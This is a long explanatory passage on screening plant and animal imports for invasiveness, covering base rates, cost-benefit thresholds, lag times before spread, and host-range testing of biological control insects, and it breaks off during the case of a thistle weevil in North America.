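Repeated attempts can make a species much more likely to establish. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a worldwide set of 1,466 bird introductions, counted by attempt rather than by species, of which 744, or 51%, failed. If every attempt had the same independent 49% chance of success, a species released in three places would have an 87% chance of establishing in at least one of them. A high success rate per species may therefore partly reflect how hard people tried, and Jeschke had no worldwide data on the number of animals released. Small introductions can also succeed. Five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 started an invasion that covered the European continent in less than three decades.

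The rate is much lower when the count starts from species in trade. *Quantifying global colonization pressures of alien vertebrates from wildlife trade* identified 7,780 species of land vertebrate in the live animal trade, about 86% of which were traded outside their native range. Of those, 12.2% had established somewhere. The figures for birds and mammals, 50% and 79%, are higher because they start from species that people had introduced, whereas many animals in the trade never leave their cages. The trade figure is therefore more useful to an official deciding whether to allow a new pet, while a rate that starts from introduction suits a garden shrub better, because the shrub lives outdoors.

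These counts only approximate the base rate that a screen faces, because importers choose what to propose and their choices may not resemble past introductions. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune, in *When to ignore advice* (1999), found estimates for introduced plants ranging from 0.01% to 17% and took 2% as a likely value. The Australian government's counts, at 1.7%, suggest that 2% is about right for plants in general. For vertebrates, about 20% seems more realistic.

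### What a low base rate does to a screen

Take 1,000 species proposed for import and a screen with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful species rejected | 18 | 180 |
| Harmless species rejected | 98 | 80 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 16% | 69% |
| Harmful species accepted | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless species accepted | 882 | 720 |

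At a base rate of 2%, the screen rejects 116 species, 98 of which would have done no harm. At 20%, the same screen rejects 260, and most of those rejections are right. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune used this effect to question what high accuracy in tests means.

The result is worse at the WRA's average accuracy, which is 90% for major invaders and 70% for non-invaders. At a base rate of 2%, 20 of every 1,000 plants would become weeds. Rejecting every plant the WRA doesn't clear would keep out 18 of those weeds and 294 harmless plants, so only about 6% of the rejected plants would have become weeds.

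A screen that caught all 20 weeds instead of 18 would still reject 98 harmless species, so the share of rejections that are correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99%, while still catching 18 weeds, would cut mistaken rejections to about 10 and raise that share to 65%. When harm is rare, most errors come from the large harmless group, so improving accuracy on that group does the most to make rejections reliable.

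Lonsdale thought this could settle much of the disagreement between ecologists who called prediction futile and those who reported accurate screens. Both groups could be right, because how often a screen rejects known weeds is a different question from how likely a rejected plant is to become a weed.

Nobody knows the base rate well enough to choose a column of the table. In *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung accounted for this uncertainty in their calculation. In one version, they gave the base rate a probability distribution with a most likely value of 2%, an average of 5%, and about one chance in 100 of exceeding 17%. They drew a base rate from that distribution, resampled the 370 Australian plants so that weeds appeared at roughly that rate, and fitted a curve relating WRA scores to the chance of being a weed. Repeating this 1,000 times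 gave an average probability for each score and a measure of its uncertainty.

Plants that score from 1 to 5 on the WRA, and so need further evaluation, had average probabilities between 2% and 6.4%. For a score of 5, the uncertainty interval ran from zero to 26%. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how common weeds are among proposed plants, so better questions about each plant would not remove it. Better records of which plants importers propose and what happens to them afterwards would help more.

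### The point at which rejection becomes worthwhile

A rejection that is probably mistaken can still be sensible. Let B be the benefit of letting in a harmless species and L the loss from letting in a harmful one, and let p be the probability that this species is harmful. Rejecting it leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. The expected value of accepting it is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Rejection is better when this is negative. Moving the terms around gives the rule: reject when

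p > B ÷ (B + L)

If a weed costs 50 times what a harmless plant is worth, the government should reject any plant whose chance of becoming a weed is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. It should therefore reject a plant with a 16% chance, even though that plant would probably be harmless. If a weed costs only 5 times what a harmless plant is worth, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, and the government should let in the same plant, with the same biology and screening result.

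This explains the title *When to ignore advice*. A screen is worth running only when a pass and a fail would lead to different decisions. With a base rate of 2% and a loss of 5 times the benefit, even a species that fails a 90% accurate screen is just below the threshold for rejection, so the best policy is to admit everything and save the cost of screening. At a base rate of 20%, about 2.7% of the species that pass the screen are harmful. If the loss is 50 times the benefit, that's still too risky, and the best policy is to admit nothing.

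Using the rule requires values for B and L. Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011) assigned these values for American plant imports in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*. They assumed that the country gets the benefit of trade whether or not the plant later invades, so their threshold is the trade benefit divided by the total loss from an invasion. This is the same rule, because L is that total loss minus the trade benefit.

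They estimated the trade benefit of an average species at $281,000 to $410,000. This is how much worse off people would be if they couldn't buy the species. It is usually less than the value of the species' sales, because a gardener who can't buy one shrub will often be nearly as happy with another. They estimated the loss from an invasive species at about $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Dividing the low benefit by the low loss, or the high by the high, gives a threshold of about 4%.

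That threshold is in the middle of the range for the WRA's "evaluate further" group, whose probabilities run from about 2% to 6%. The match may be partly luck, since the threshold comes from American economic data and the probabilities from Australian plants. But it suggests that the WRA's designers put their middle category in a sensible place without an economic model, because these are the plants for which a little more information could most easily change the decision.

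The rule also gives a rough value for that information. Suppose L is 24 times B, which makes the threshold 4%, and a plant has a 5% chance of being a weed. Accepting it has an expected value of 0.95B − 1.2B, a loss of 0.25B, so without further study the government should reject it. A perfect study would have a 95% chance of showing that the plant was safe, which would let the government accept it and gain B, so the study would be worth up to 0.95B. Real studies are slower and less certain, and some will cost more than a minor garden plant could earn.

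### Whether screening has paid

The base-rate problem gave opponents of screening a strong argument that a country turning away many harmless plants for each weed could lose more in trade than it saves in damage. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, tested this on Australia's plant programme. Their model compares the damage avoided by keeping invaders out with the cost of running the screen plus the value of species it wrongly excludes. They ran it over periods from 10 to 500 years, because people rarely eradicate an established invader and the damage can continue for a very long time.

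Keller and colleagues found that screening produced a net benefit across the range of assumptions they considered reasonable. They thought they had underestimated the benefit, because they chose low figures for damage and high figures for the value of ornamental plants. A University of Notre Dame release, *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), put the accuracy of the Australian system at nearly 90%.

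According to *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* (O'Donnell, 2006), Australia's ornamental plant industry was worth about US$4 billion, of which imported plants made up about US$2.5 billion. Invasive plants caused just over US$2 billion of damage, while the screening programme cost less than US$300,000 to run.

These totals allow a rough check, much cruder than the published model. Suppose a screen prevents a share of the damage equal to its sensitivity and loses a share of the trade equal to its false alarm rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, it would prevent $1.8 billion in damage and lose $750 million in trade. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, screening breaks even at an accuracy of about 56%. If the true damage were half the estimate, the break-even accuracy would be about 71%. The WRA has been more than 70% accurate in most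 tests, so it would probably still roughly break even or better in that case.

The damage estimate in this check may be too high, because O'Donnell's figure seems to cover invasive plants in general, not just those that arrived through the nursery trade. Lonsdale reported that people had introduced 67% of Australia's naturalised plants for ornament or agriculture. A questionnaire for importers can do little about seeds that arrive unnoticed in a shipment of grain. If the questionnaire can prevent only two-thirds of the damage, the break-even accuracy is about 65%.

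The model assumed that 5.4% of introduced species become invasive, which O'Donnell called conservative. That description is doubtful for plants, since 5.4% is about three times the share of introduced plants that Australia has proclaimed as weeds. The error may matter less than it seems, because if the total damage is $2 billion and fewer species caused it, each must have caused more on average. With a lower base rate, more harmless plants are rejected for each weed stopped, but stopping each weed is worth more. The base rate would make a large difference only if an analyst estimated the damage per species separately and multiplied it by the number of weeds, which is necessary when a country has no reliable total.

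Springborn and colleagues estimated the benefit of screening per species for the United States. They trained a statistical model on the traits of 4,953 plants, 22.4% of them weeds, and applied the 4% threshold. The model caught 59% of the weeds and wrongly rejected 23% of the harmless plants. This is well below the WRA's record, but the expected net benefit was still $100,000 to $140,000 for each species assessed.

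The benefit matches what the paper's figures would give if about 4% or 5% of proposed plants were harmful, rather than the 22.4% in the training data. At that lower rate, about nine out of ten rejected plants would have been harmless. Screening still saves money, because letting in a weed costs millions of dollars, compared with a few hundred thousand for turning away a harmless plant.

A later version of the model used four traits, according to the University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports*. The weeds tended to have medium-sized seeds, more chromosomes than their close relatives and a large native range, and to grow on both wet and dry ground. Using low estimates of damage, the researchers calculated that the screen would have kept out a third of the most noxious species while rejecting 15% of potential introductions. They estimated the net benefit at $80,000 to $140,000 or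 more per species.

Keller and colleagues had expected screening to pay even better for animals, which invade more often than plants. The first estimate for the live animal trade doesn't clearly support this. Springborn, Keller and others studied reptiles and amphibians entering the United States, and UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* gives a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming mid-range damage. That is much the same as for plants, and Keller described the benefits as comparable in PR Newswire's *Economic Study Shows Risk Assessment of Potentially Invasive Animal Species Pays Off*. The plant and animal studies used different estimates of trade and damage, and reptiles may not be typical of animals, so the prediction could still hold for mammals or fish.

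### Damage estimates and delayed losses

All of these results depend on damage estimates, and those are poor. David Pimentel and colleagues made the first widely cited estimate of what invasions cost overall. Haubrock and colleagues note that critics found it biased, with inconsistent methods, speculative extrapolation and figures that were hard to trace to a source. *Economic Impacts of Non-Native Forest Insects in the Continental United States* reports that economic data exist for perhaps 1% to 2% of invaders, and that studies of total costs have counted some items twice and ignored people's ability to switch to substitutes. If a pest kills the ash trees in a city's streets and the city plants maples, the loss is the cost of replacement and some years of shade, rather than the value of every ash tree forever.

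Other errors make the damage look too small instead of too large. The Australian estimate consisted largely of the direct cost of control, such as herbicide. It left out lost recreation, the time people spend pulling weeds, and harm to nature. For example, athel pine crowds out native eucalypts along Australian riverbanks, and spending on herbicide is a poor measure of that loss. Haubrock and colleagues think some such losses may be impossible to express in money.

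*Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* reviews work based on InvaCost, a database of the costs of invasions, and considers the database's totals conservative because so many costs are missing. Critics object that the database records costs but not benefits. This objection is weaker against the import models, which count the value of trade, but it still applies to an invasive plant that people keep using after it spreads, such as a pasture grass that feeds cattle but also fuels fires on neighboring farms.

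Using averages also causes problems. The American plant model compares each plant's probability of invading with the average cost of a weed and the average value of a harmless import. This sets the same threshold for a rare orchid wanted by a few collectors as for a grass that farmers would sow over thousands of square kilometres. The grass is worth more to the economy, but it would also do far more damage if it became invasive. A threshold of 4% could easily be too strict for one of these plants and too lax for the other.

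The timing of the damage can matter more than any of these factors in deciding whether rejecting a species pays. Economists usually discount future losses, giving a dollar of damage less weight the later it occurs. A dollar lost in 50 years counts as 14 cents today at a discount rate of 4% a year, and as 37 cents at 2%. Suppose a plant earns its sellers the same amount every year forever, and starts doing a constant amount of damage each year after 50 years. For the damage to outweigh the earnings, the yearly damage would have to be more than about 7 times the yearly earnings at 4%, or about 2.7 times at 2%.

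The choice of period has a similar effect. Over ten years, the lost sales of a rejected plant count in full, but the damage from this imaginary weed is not counted at all. Over 500 years, with no discounting, the damage would count for 450 years. Keller and colleagues tested periods across this range, so their conclusion does not rest on a single convenient one. But calculating over centuries requires assuming that people will still want the same plants and will have found no cheap way to control the weeds.

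Uncertainty about the discount rate tends to increase the weight of distant losses. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a dollar of damage in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or about a tenth of a cent today, which averages to nearly 19 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only 2 cents, despite the even chance that the damage is worth 37 cents.

The models may also undervalue caution because the rule p > B ÷ (B + L) leaves out the value of being able to change the decision later. A government can reverse a rejection next year if the plant turns out to be safe, but it can rarely reverse an invasion. Where new information is likely to arrive soon, perhaps because another country is already growing the plant, the threshold for letting it in ought to be stricter than the rule implies.

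With the American plant figures and a base rate of about 4.5%, the first version of the screen would still break even if the true loss from an invasion were only around 40% of the estimate. But at a 4% discount rate, the gain would also disappear if the whole loss came a little over 20 years later than assumed.

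## Planting and herbarium records of the delay before spread

How long introduced plants take to spread matters because the timing of damage affects whether screening is worthwhile. Published average delays range from 5 to 170 years. Some of this variation is real, but much of it depends on whether researchers used planting lists, dried specimens, or observers' notes.

### Three kinds of record

A planting list or nursery catalogue shows when people began to grow a plant. A flora, an inventory of a region's wild plants, shows when botanists accepted that it was growing by itself. In 1995 the ecologist Kowarik compared these dates for woody plants introduced to Europe. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler, 2009) gives the resulting average delays as 170 years for trees and 131 years for shrubs.

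*Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025), a New Zealand study, used nursery catalogues covering more than 130 years. Of the 1,395 ornamental species in them, 340 had naturalised by 2020, on average 60 years after they first appeared for sale.

Herbaria keep dried plants, each labelled with the place and date of collection. Robeck, Essl and colleagues, in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (2024), used these labels to follow 5,711 combinations of species and region, covering 3,505 naturalised species in nine regions. They found a lag in 35% of the combinations, averaging about 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in the United Kingdom, first recorded there in 1613. Velvetleaf, brought to the United States as a possible fibre crop, can stay dormant for 50 years before it expands into corn and soybean fields, according to UC Davis.

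The third kind of record comes from people who planted species and then tracked them. In 1919 Harold Lyon began planting hundreds of foreign species in the Manoa Valley near Honolulu, on behalf of Hawaii's sugar planters, to find trees that could restore damaged watersheds. He usually planted 6 to 30 of each species and did little weeding after the start. From 1921 to 1950, Lyon and the grounds manager reported every year on which species were escaping, and staff of the arboretum that later took over the site kept taking notes. Daehler found that 23 of the species had since become invasive pests. The 21 woody species took an average of 14 years to begin spreading, and the two herbs an average of 5.

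| Record | Start of the lag | End of the lag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik, Europe | Plant appears on a planting list | Plant appears in a flora | 170 years for trees, 131 for shrubs |
| *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times*, New Zealand | Plant appears in a nursery catalogue | Botanists record it as naturalised | 60 years |
| Robeck and colleagues, nine regions | First specimen | Specimens become more frequent | About 40 years, where there is a lag |
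| Daehler, Hawaii | Planting | Observers report seedlings beyond the planting | 14 years for woody plants, 5 for herbs |

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Floras may appear decades apart, so a tree that first seeded itself in 1850 might not enter one until 1890, which would add 40 years to its apparent lag. A lag measured from herbarium records, by contrast, often begins when the plant is already growing wild and ends when it becomes more common.

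Lyon's plants also had better opportunities to spread. They stood in recovering vegetation close to natural or semi-natural land, whereas a tree in a European city square may drop its seeds on paving for a century. Hawaii's climate also lets plants grow all year. Kowarik noted that many of the European species with long lags were adapted to warmer places, so their recent spread may have followed a warming climate.

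The choice of plants probably affects the average lag too. Daehler included only plants that became pests, while the other studies included any plant that had naturalised. In New Zealand, ornamental plants that invade natural areas had shorter lags than other naturalised ornamentals, and how often nurseries listed them did not explain the difference. Average lags may therefore be shorter for pests than for naturalised plants in general.

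Even the Hawaiian records may overstate the lags. Lyon planted 20 of the 23 species between 1920 and 1935, yet observers reported 16 of the 23 first escapes in the seven years from 1937 to 1943. Either something in the valley changed around then, or the observers began to search harder, in which case some plants had escaped earlier than the reports show.

### How records create a false lag

Botanists rarely survey a plant systematically before it becomes a problem, so researchers estimate the lag before it spread from the number of herbarium specimens collected each year. That number depends on how much botanists collect as well as how common the plant is. Suppose botanists collected 100 specimens of foreign plants a year in 1900 and 1,000 a year in 1960, and one weed always made up 1% of them. Its specimens would rise from 1 to 10 a year, which looks like an invasion even if the weed never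 spread.

Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases* (2015), corrected for this with the model

expected specimens in year t = N(t) × e^f(t)

Here N(t) is the number of specimens of all foreign plants collected in year t, and f(t) describes how common the species is among them. If a species has a lag, f(t) stays flat until some year and then rises. The researchers fitted the model with and without such a break and chose the version that explained the data better, after a penalty for complexity. The correction can't account for collectors who start looking for a particular plant because it has become notorious.

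Earlier studies had used the running total of specimens instead. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme, in *Lag phases in alien plant invasions* (2010), fitted a curve in two parts, one for the lag and one for the increase. A running total carries each year's error into every later year, so the points on the curve are not independent and the statistics look more certain than they should. In the best-fitting curves, the rate of collecting jumps as soon as the lag ends and later falls to zero, which is unlikely unless collectors lose interest in the plant.

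The earlier analyses found lags in at least 95% of cases in New Zealand and 77% in the American Midwest. Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed the same specimens with a different method and found lags in 28% of cases in New Zealand and 40% in the Midwest.

Those lower figures still depend on how researchers treat years without specimens. Yorkshire fog, a pasture grass, has only 50 specimens from New Zealand's South Island, with a gap of more than six decades near the beginning of the record. The lag is 92 years if empty years mean that the grass was rare, but there is no significant lag if they mean only that nobody collected it. Treating all empty years as missing data cut the share of plants with a lag from 28% to 12% in New Zealand and from 40% to 25% in the Midwest.

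Robeck and colleagues used the improved method, but their 35% figure has the same weakness and could be too high. It could also be too low, because the test easily misses a short lag when there are only 15 or 20 specimens.

The date of the first specimen can also be an unreliable guide to when a plant arrived. The first South African specimen of serrated tussock, a South American grass, dates from 1952, although farmers there knew the plant before 1930. A late first specimen makes the lag look shorter than it was. For the same grass in Australia, Robeck and colleagues list a first record from 1770 and a lag of 221 years, the longest in that country. British settlement didn't begin until 1788, so the 1770 date is probably wrong and most of the lag probably didn't happen.

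A plant can also spread while its numbers look flat. European sea rocket, a beach plant, is recorded in 603 Australian specimens, and Hyndman and colleagues estimated that its lag lasted 52 years and ended in 1949. But during those years collectors found it in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria, so it was already spreading along the whole southern coast.

Steady growth can look like a lag even in perfect records. Suppose a weed starts with 10 plants and doubles every five years. After 50 years there are about 10,000 plants, which could easily go unnoticed in a large country, and after 100 years there are about 10 million. On a graph of the whole century, the first half looks flat, although the growth rate never changed.

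In *The effect of propagule size on the invasion of an alien insect* (2005), Memmott, Craze and colleagues tested this in the field with a sap-sucking insect released in New Zealand to control a weed. They made 55 releases along a line 135 kilometres long, in groups of 2, 4, 10, 30, 90 or 270 insects, and followed them for six years. Most colonies shrank in the first year, and the survivors then grew exponentially. Small releases seemed to have longer lags only because they started with fewer insects. At the same growth rate, a colony of 2 needs about seven more doublings than a colony of 270 to reach the same size.

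Ecologists disagree about whether to call the delay that ordinary growth produces a lag. According to Hawks, in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, Crooks and Soulé called it an "inherent" lag in 1999 and used "prolonged" for a longer delay. Hyndman and colleagues reject the term "inherent lag" because nothing about the growth changes.

A farmer sees no weeds for 50 years in either case, but a careful count after ten years would distinguish the two. A population that doubles every five years would have four times as many plants by then, while one that is stable until something else changes would show no increase. Better monitoring can therefore shorten the first kind of delay much more easily than the second.

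### The causes of lags, and which a screener could foresee

Lags do not seem to depend mainly on the plant, because the same species often has a lag in one region and none in another. Robeck and colleagues compared 1,292 species that had naturalised in more than one of the regions they studied. Of these, 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others, 12% had one in every region, and 30% never had one.

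Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If every plant had a 35% chance of a lag in every region, a plant in two regions would have a 12% chance of a lag in both and a 42% chance of a lag in neither. For a plant in three regions, the figures would be 4% and 27%. The species in this comparison had data from an average of about 2.7 regions. Robeck and colleagues thought it might be easier to identify species that never have lags than those that do, but the 30% of species without a lag in any region is about what chance would produce. Knowing the species seems to be little help in predicting whether it will have a lag in a new place, so a screener has to rely on the particular causes of lags.

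**Time to maturity.** A plant can't spread by seed until it is old enough to produce seed. Growers often know this age before anyone exports the plant, so it is the easiest cause of delay to allow for. It explains only part of the delay in Hawaii, where 19 of the 23 invaders start reproducing within five years of planting. For 11 of the 23, the first reported escape came at least ten years after the plant reached the latest age given for first reproduction. These dates don't support Daehler's statement that all the invaders began to spread within a few years of maturity. In the herbarium study, perennials made up 63% of the plants with lags of more than a century.

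Small founding numbers also delay invasions and can prevent them. Larger releases of the New Zealand insect were more likely to establish, but release size mattered only in the first year. Colonies that survived that year had a 96% chance of surviving from then on, provided nobody destroyed the site. Some releases of only two or four insects lasted five years. A plant that needs pollen from another plant has an additional problem when there are few others. Robeck and colleagues found that annuals able to fertilise themselves were less likely to have a lag. An assessor can look up how a plant reproduces and ask how many the importer plans to bring in, but can only guess how many more of them gardeners will plant over the next 50 years.

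Most figs depend on one or a few species of wasp for pollination. A fig tree planted where its wasp is absent produces no viable seed, so it looks harmless. The dependence is often known before release, so an assessor could record that the tree is safe only while the wasp is absent. Predicting when the wasp will arrive is much harder. Importing the wasp, which is harmless in itself, could also turn a fig imported earlier into a weed.

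Adaptation is probably the hardest cause of delay to foresee, because the form of the plant that eventually spreads may not exist at the time of screening. A small population may need many generations to develop new combinations of genes that suit local conditions. Later imports can speed this up by bringing in different genes. Some biologists have proposed that crossing with native relatives often starts invasions, though the evidence that this is a general cause is weak. A screener could at least note whether close relatives grow nearby.

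A species may spread late because people first planted it in a part of the country that barely suits it, and it spreads only after reaching a better climate. Robeck and colleagues tested this idea on 553 species by comparing the climates where each one grew during its lag and afterwards. The average climate had shifted significantly for 81% of them, usually towards colder places. On average, 44% of a species' later records came from climates outside the range recorded during its lag.

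Plants spreading for other reasons could also reach new climates. To check, Robeck and colleagues took 1,849 plants without a lag, split each one's records at random into an earlier and a later part, and measured the climate shift between the two. The shifts were smaller than for plants with a lag, which supports the climate explanation. But only about 4% of the specimens in the main comparison came from the lag phase, and the shifts were smaller for plants with more early specimens. Some plants may already have been growing in the "new" climate without anyone collecting them there. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out sampling problems.

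If climate is the cause of the delay, an assessor can partly foresee it by comparing the plant's native climate with the climate in every part of the country, including places where nobody yet plans to grow the plant.

A change in the surroundings can end the delay before a species spreads. The spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean, was present at low numbers in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, until an abnormally cold summer brought the water close to the temperatures it prefers in its native range. Billions of water fleas thrived that year and laid eggs for the next, and they have been prominent ever since, according to the University of Wisconsin.

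The change that ends the delay can even be an environmental improvement. Biologists first found an American clam, *Anadara transversa*, in the northern Adriatic in 2000, when it already occupied 200 kilometres of coast. *Historical ecology of a biological invasion* (Albano, Gallmetzer and colleagues, 2017) reports shells of the clam in layers of seabed mud dated as far back as the mid-1970s. For about 25 years, hardly any of the clams grew large enough to breed. Mercury and other metals peaked in the same layers, and young clams of two native kinds were also scarce there. The paper concludes that pollution had stopped the clam from establishing, although larvae kept arriving, probably in ships' ballast water. The clam established once the worst contamination had passed. A survey in 1985 could have found it and correctly reported that it was not breeding.

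A screener might foresee broadly that summers will vary or that pollution will fall, but not which species will benefit or when. Explanations made afterwards also call for some caution, because several things usually change in the years before an invasion takes off. Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, simulated a population spreading across a fragmented landscape and ended the lag themselves by suddenly changing how the species dispersed. Even in this controlled setting, they could barely predict lags, and there was a real risk of attributing the end of a lag to a coincidental change. The evidence for the clam is stronger than most because the native species responded to the same pollution, but it comes from only two sites.

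### How long a field trial would have to last

Daehler concluded from the Hawaiian dates that if most invaders begin to spread soon after planting, a government could test a doubtful species by planting it on a controlled site and seeing whether it escapes. The dates show how many of the 23 invaders would have escaped during a trial of a given length. The last column shows what a harmless plant's sales would still be worth if the trial delayed them, at the 4% discount rate used earlier.

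| Length of trial | Invaders caught | Share caught | Value left in a harmless plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 of 23 | 17% | 82% |
| 10 years | 8 of 23 | 35% | 68% |
| 15 years | 11 of 23 | 48% | 56% |
| 20 years | 22 of 23 | 96% | 46% |

Extending a trial from 15 to 20 years would have doubled the number caught, from 11 to 22. A five-year trial, probably the longest most importers would accept, would have missed 19 of the 23.

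Even the four early catches are weaker evidence than they seem. Arboretum staff planted three of the four species after 1978, and observers have recorded two of those three as pests only on the arboretum's own grounds. Among the 20 species planted by 1935, a five-year trial would have caught one, a giant fern. But if observers in the 1920s and 1930s overlooked early escapes, a well-run modern trial would do better than the table shows.

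Daehler wanted trials for potentially valuable plants for which the usual pre-entry assessment is inconclusive. This makes sense because the potential value of these plants best justifies the expense, and the assessment has already screened out the most obvious weeds.

The Hawaiian table lists only species that became pests, so it cannot show how many harmless plants a trial would reject. Some of the hundreds of other species may also have seeded themselves around the valley without doing harm. Rejecting every plant that escapes could therefore have excellent sensitivity but poor specificity, and when weeds are rare, most of the rejected plants could be harmless.

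Location also limits what a trial can show. The Manoa Valley is warm and wet, and Lyon planted on 111 hectares of it. A plant might pass a trial on a small plot in a cool, dry district and still spread quickly elsewhere in the same country. A trial also cannot reveal what a plant will do once a missing pollinator arrives or in an unusual summer.

A trial is also a kind of introduction. Lyon's planting programme was meant to find useful trees, but it became a source of seedlings in the valley. A safe trial would need isolation from land where the species could grow, frequent searches for escaped seedlings, and a firm rule for removing the plants at the first sign of escape.

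### Plants that are only harmless so far

None of the 23 Hawaiian invaders began to spread between 23 and 89 years after planting. Daehler took this as evidence that most invasions start within a decade or two. But the table includes only plants that had escaped and that people had come to regard as pests. A plant that first escaped in 1995 would have had 14 years to be recognized as a pest before the paper appeared, while one that escaped in 1938 would have had about 70, so the table may be missing some slow invaders.

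This is censoring, and Lonsdale warned that it also affects tests of the WRA. Whether it makes a screen look better than it is depends on which weeds the screen catches. Suppose a country imports 1,000 plants, of which 100 will become weeds, 50 within 50 years (fast weeds) and 50 later (slow weeds). Two screens each wrongly reject 90 of the 900 harmless plants and catch 45 of the 50 fast weeds. Screen A also catches 45 of the slow weeds, while screen B catches only 15.

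| | As measured after 50 years | Once all the weeds have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Screen A: weeds rejected | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Screen A: rejections that were right | 45 of 180 (25%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Screen B: weeds rejected | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Screen B: rejections that were right | 45 of 150 (30%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

After 50 years, the two screens appear equally sensitive, and B's rejections appear slightly more accurate. The test understates A's accuracy because half the weeds that A correctly rejected still count as false alarms. It greatly overstates B's sensitivity because most of the weeds that B let in still count as harmless.

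The WRA could well resemble screen B, because it relies on records of invasion elsewhere, and plants that are slow to start spreading have had less chance to build up such records. Nobody has measured how much worse it performs on these plants, and doing so would require waiting to see which of them become weeds.

New Zealand's nursery catalogues contain 1,055 species that had not naturalised by 2020, and some may still do so. The country has strictly limited imports of ornamental plants for only about 30 years, while the average lag is 60 years. That average covers only the 340 species whose lag has ended, so it will probably rise if more of the others naturalise. Ecologists call the invasions still to come from past imports an invasion debt. This debt may include fewer serious weeds than its size suggests, because plants that invade natural areas have tended to appear earlier than the rest.

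Researchers can include plants that have not yet naturalised in their analysis instead of treating them as harmless. Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, did this with the hazard function, which gives the chance that a plant will naturalise at a particular time if it has not done so before then. Duncan predicted that lags would shorten as gardening grew more popular, because more plantings mean more chances to escape, and found support for this in British records. If so, a growing plant trade adds to the invasion debt by bringing in more species, but also makes some of the species in that debt naturalise sooner.

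The New Zealand study found no significant change in lags over time. Trends in lag length are easy to misread, because a plant introduced in 1990 cannot yet have shown a lag of 60 years. In the specimens from New Zealand and the Midwest, later arrivals had much shorter lags (correlations of −0.62 and −0.70), but Hyndman and colleagues thought this was almost certainly an artefact.

Records are especially incomplete for the most recent years because reports take time to reach databases. The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down* describes work by Brock and colleagues, who found that this delay alone can make recent invasions look rarer than they are. Robeck and colleagues left out specimens from 2014 onwards for this reason. Counts of faults in recently merged code are similarly incomplete, since some bugs stay hidden for years.

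Crooks, in *Lag times and exotic species* (2005), recommended assuming that any introduced species could do harm, however long it has behaved consistently. This rule is workable for new imports and close to what Australia does. It gives little guidance on plants already in the country, because no agency can watch more than a thousand garden species equally closely. The New Zealand study suggests starting with the species that nurseries have sold most widely.

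## Case records of biological control agents that did harm through other species

Biological control is the deliberate release of one organism to suppress another, such as an insect that eats a weed. The insect is meant to spread and is hard to recall, so governments now usually require tests before release. Insects that passed their tests and still did harm show what the tests leave out. Some ate plants they were not meant to eat. Others ate only the weed but did harm through animals that fed on the insects or nested in the weed.

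### How host-range testing works

An insect's host range is the set of plants it can live on. Researchers begin with records and field surveys from the native region, which help them find the candidate insects with the narrowest diets.

They then choose which plants to test. A specialist insect recognises its food by particular traits, which the plant's close relatives are most likely to share. Testers therefore start with the weed's nearest relatives, then move to more distant ones, and add crops and other valued plants. Weyl reports in *Correction* that Australian researchers assessed 68 other plant species for a weevil that attacks the weed parthenium. South African researchers tested the weevil on 38 species from parthenium's own family, the daisies, and on 13 sunflower varieties.

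A no-choice test shows what an insect can live on. Testers shut it in with a single plant species and see whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that reach adulthood. A choice test shows which plants the insect prefers when offered several at once, usually including the weed. Laboratory results can overstate the danger. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* gives the example of a spider mite that laid eggs on dwarf beans during testing but never colonises beans outdoors.

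Finally, a regulator reviews the results and decides whether to permit the release. Landcare Research explains that some damage to other plants may be acceptable if leaving the weed alone would do more. But researchers gave up a very promising insect for controlling broom because it might have damaged kowhai, a native New Zealand tree.

Host-range tests, which check which plants an insect will attack, used to be much less thorough. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) divides their history into three periods. Until 1960, testers either did no host-range tests or mainly checked that crops were safe. From 1961 to 1990, they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually those from its home region. Since about 1990, they have increasingly tested plants native to the country where the insect would be released.

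### The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* and native thistles

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a European weevil that develops in the flower heads of thistles. North American ranchers wanted it to control musk thistle, an introduced weed. *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) describes the tests European researchers carried out in the 1960s, almost entirely on European thistles. Given no alternative, adult weevils fed on 12 of 16 species. Larvae completed their development on all four species tested. The only North American thistle was used only in adult feeding trials, so nobody checked whether larvae could grow on it.

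The researchers expected little harm to native thistles because the weevil preferred musk thistle and grew better on it, and because the native species were sparse. Some ranchers saw damage to native thistles as a bonus.

Releases of the weevil in North America began in 1968, and biologists soon found it on native thistles. They found the worst damage much later, on Platte thistle in the prairies of Nebraska. Louda (1998), in *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus*, reports that no weevils emerged from Platte thistles collected at two nature preserves from 1977 to 1993. By 1996, weevils had cut the plant's seed production by 86% on top of the losses to native insects. The number of plants in the monitored plots then fell sharply. The harm to this species therefore began about 25 years after the first releases.

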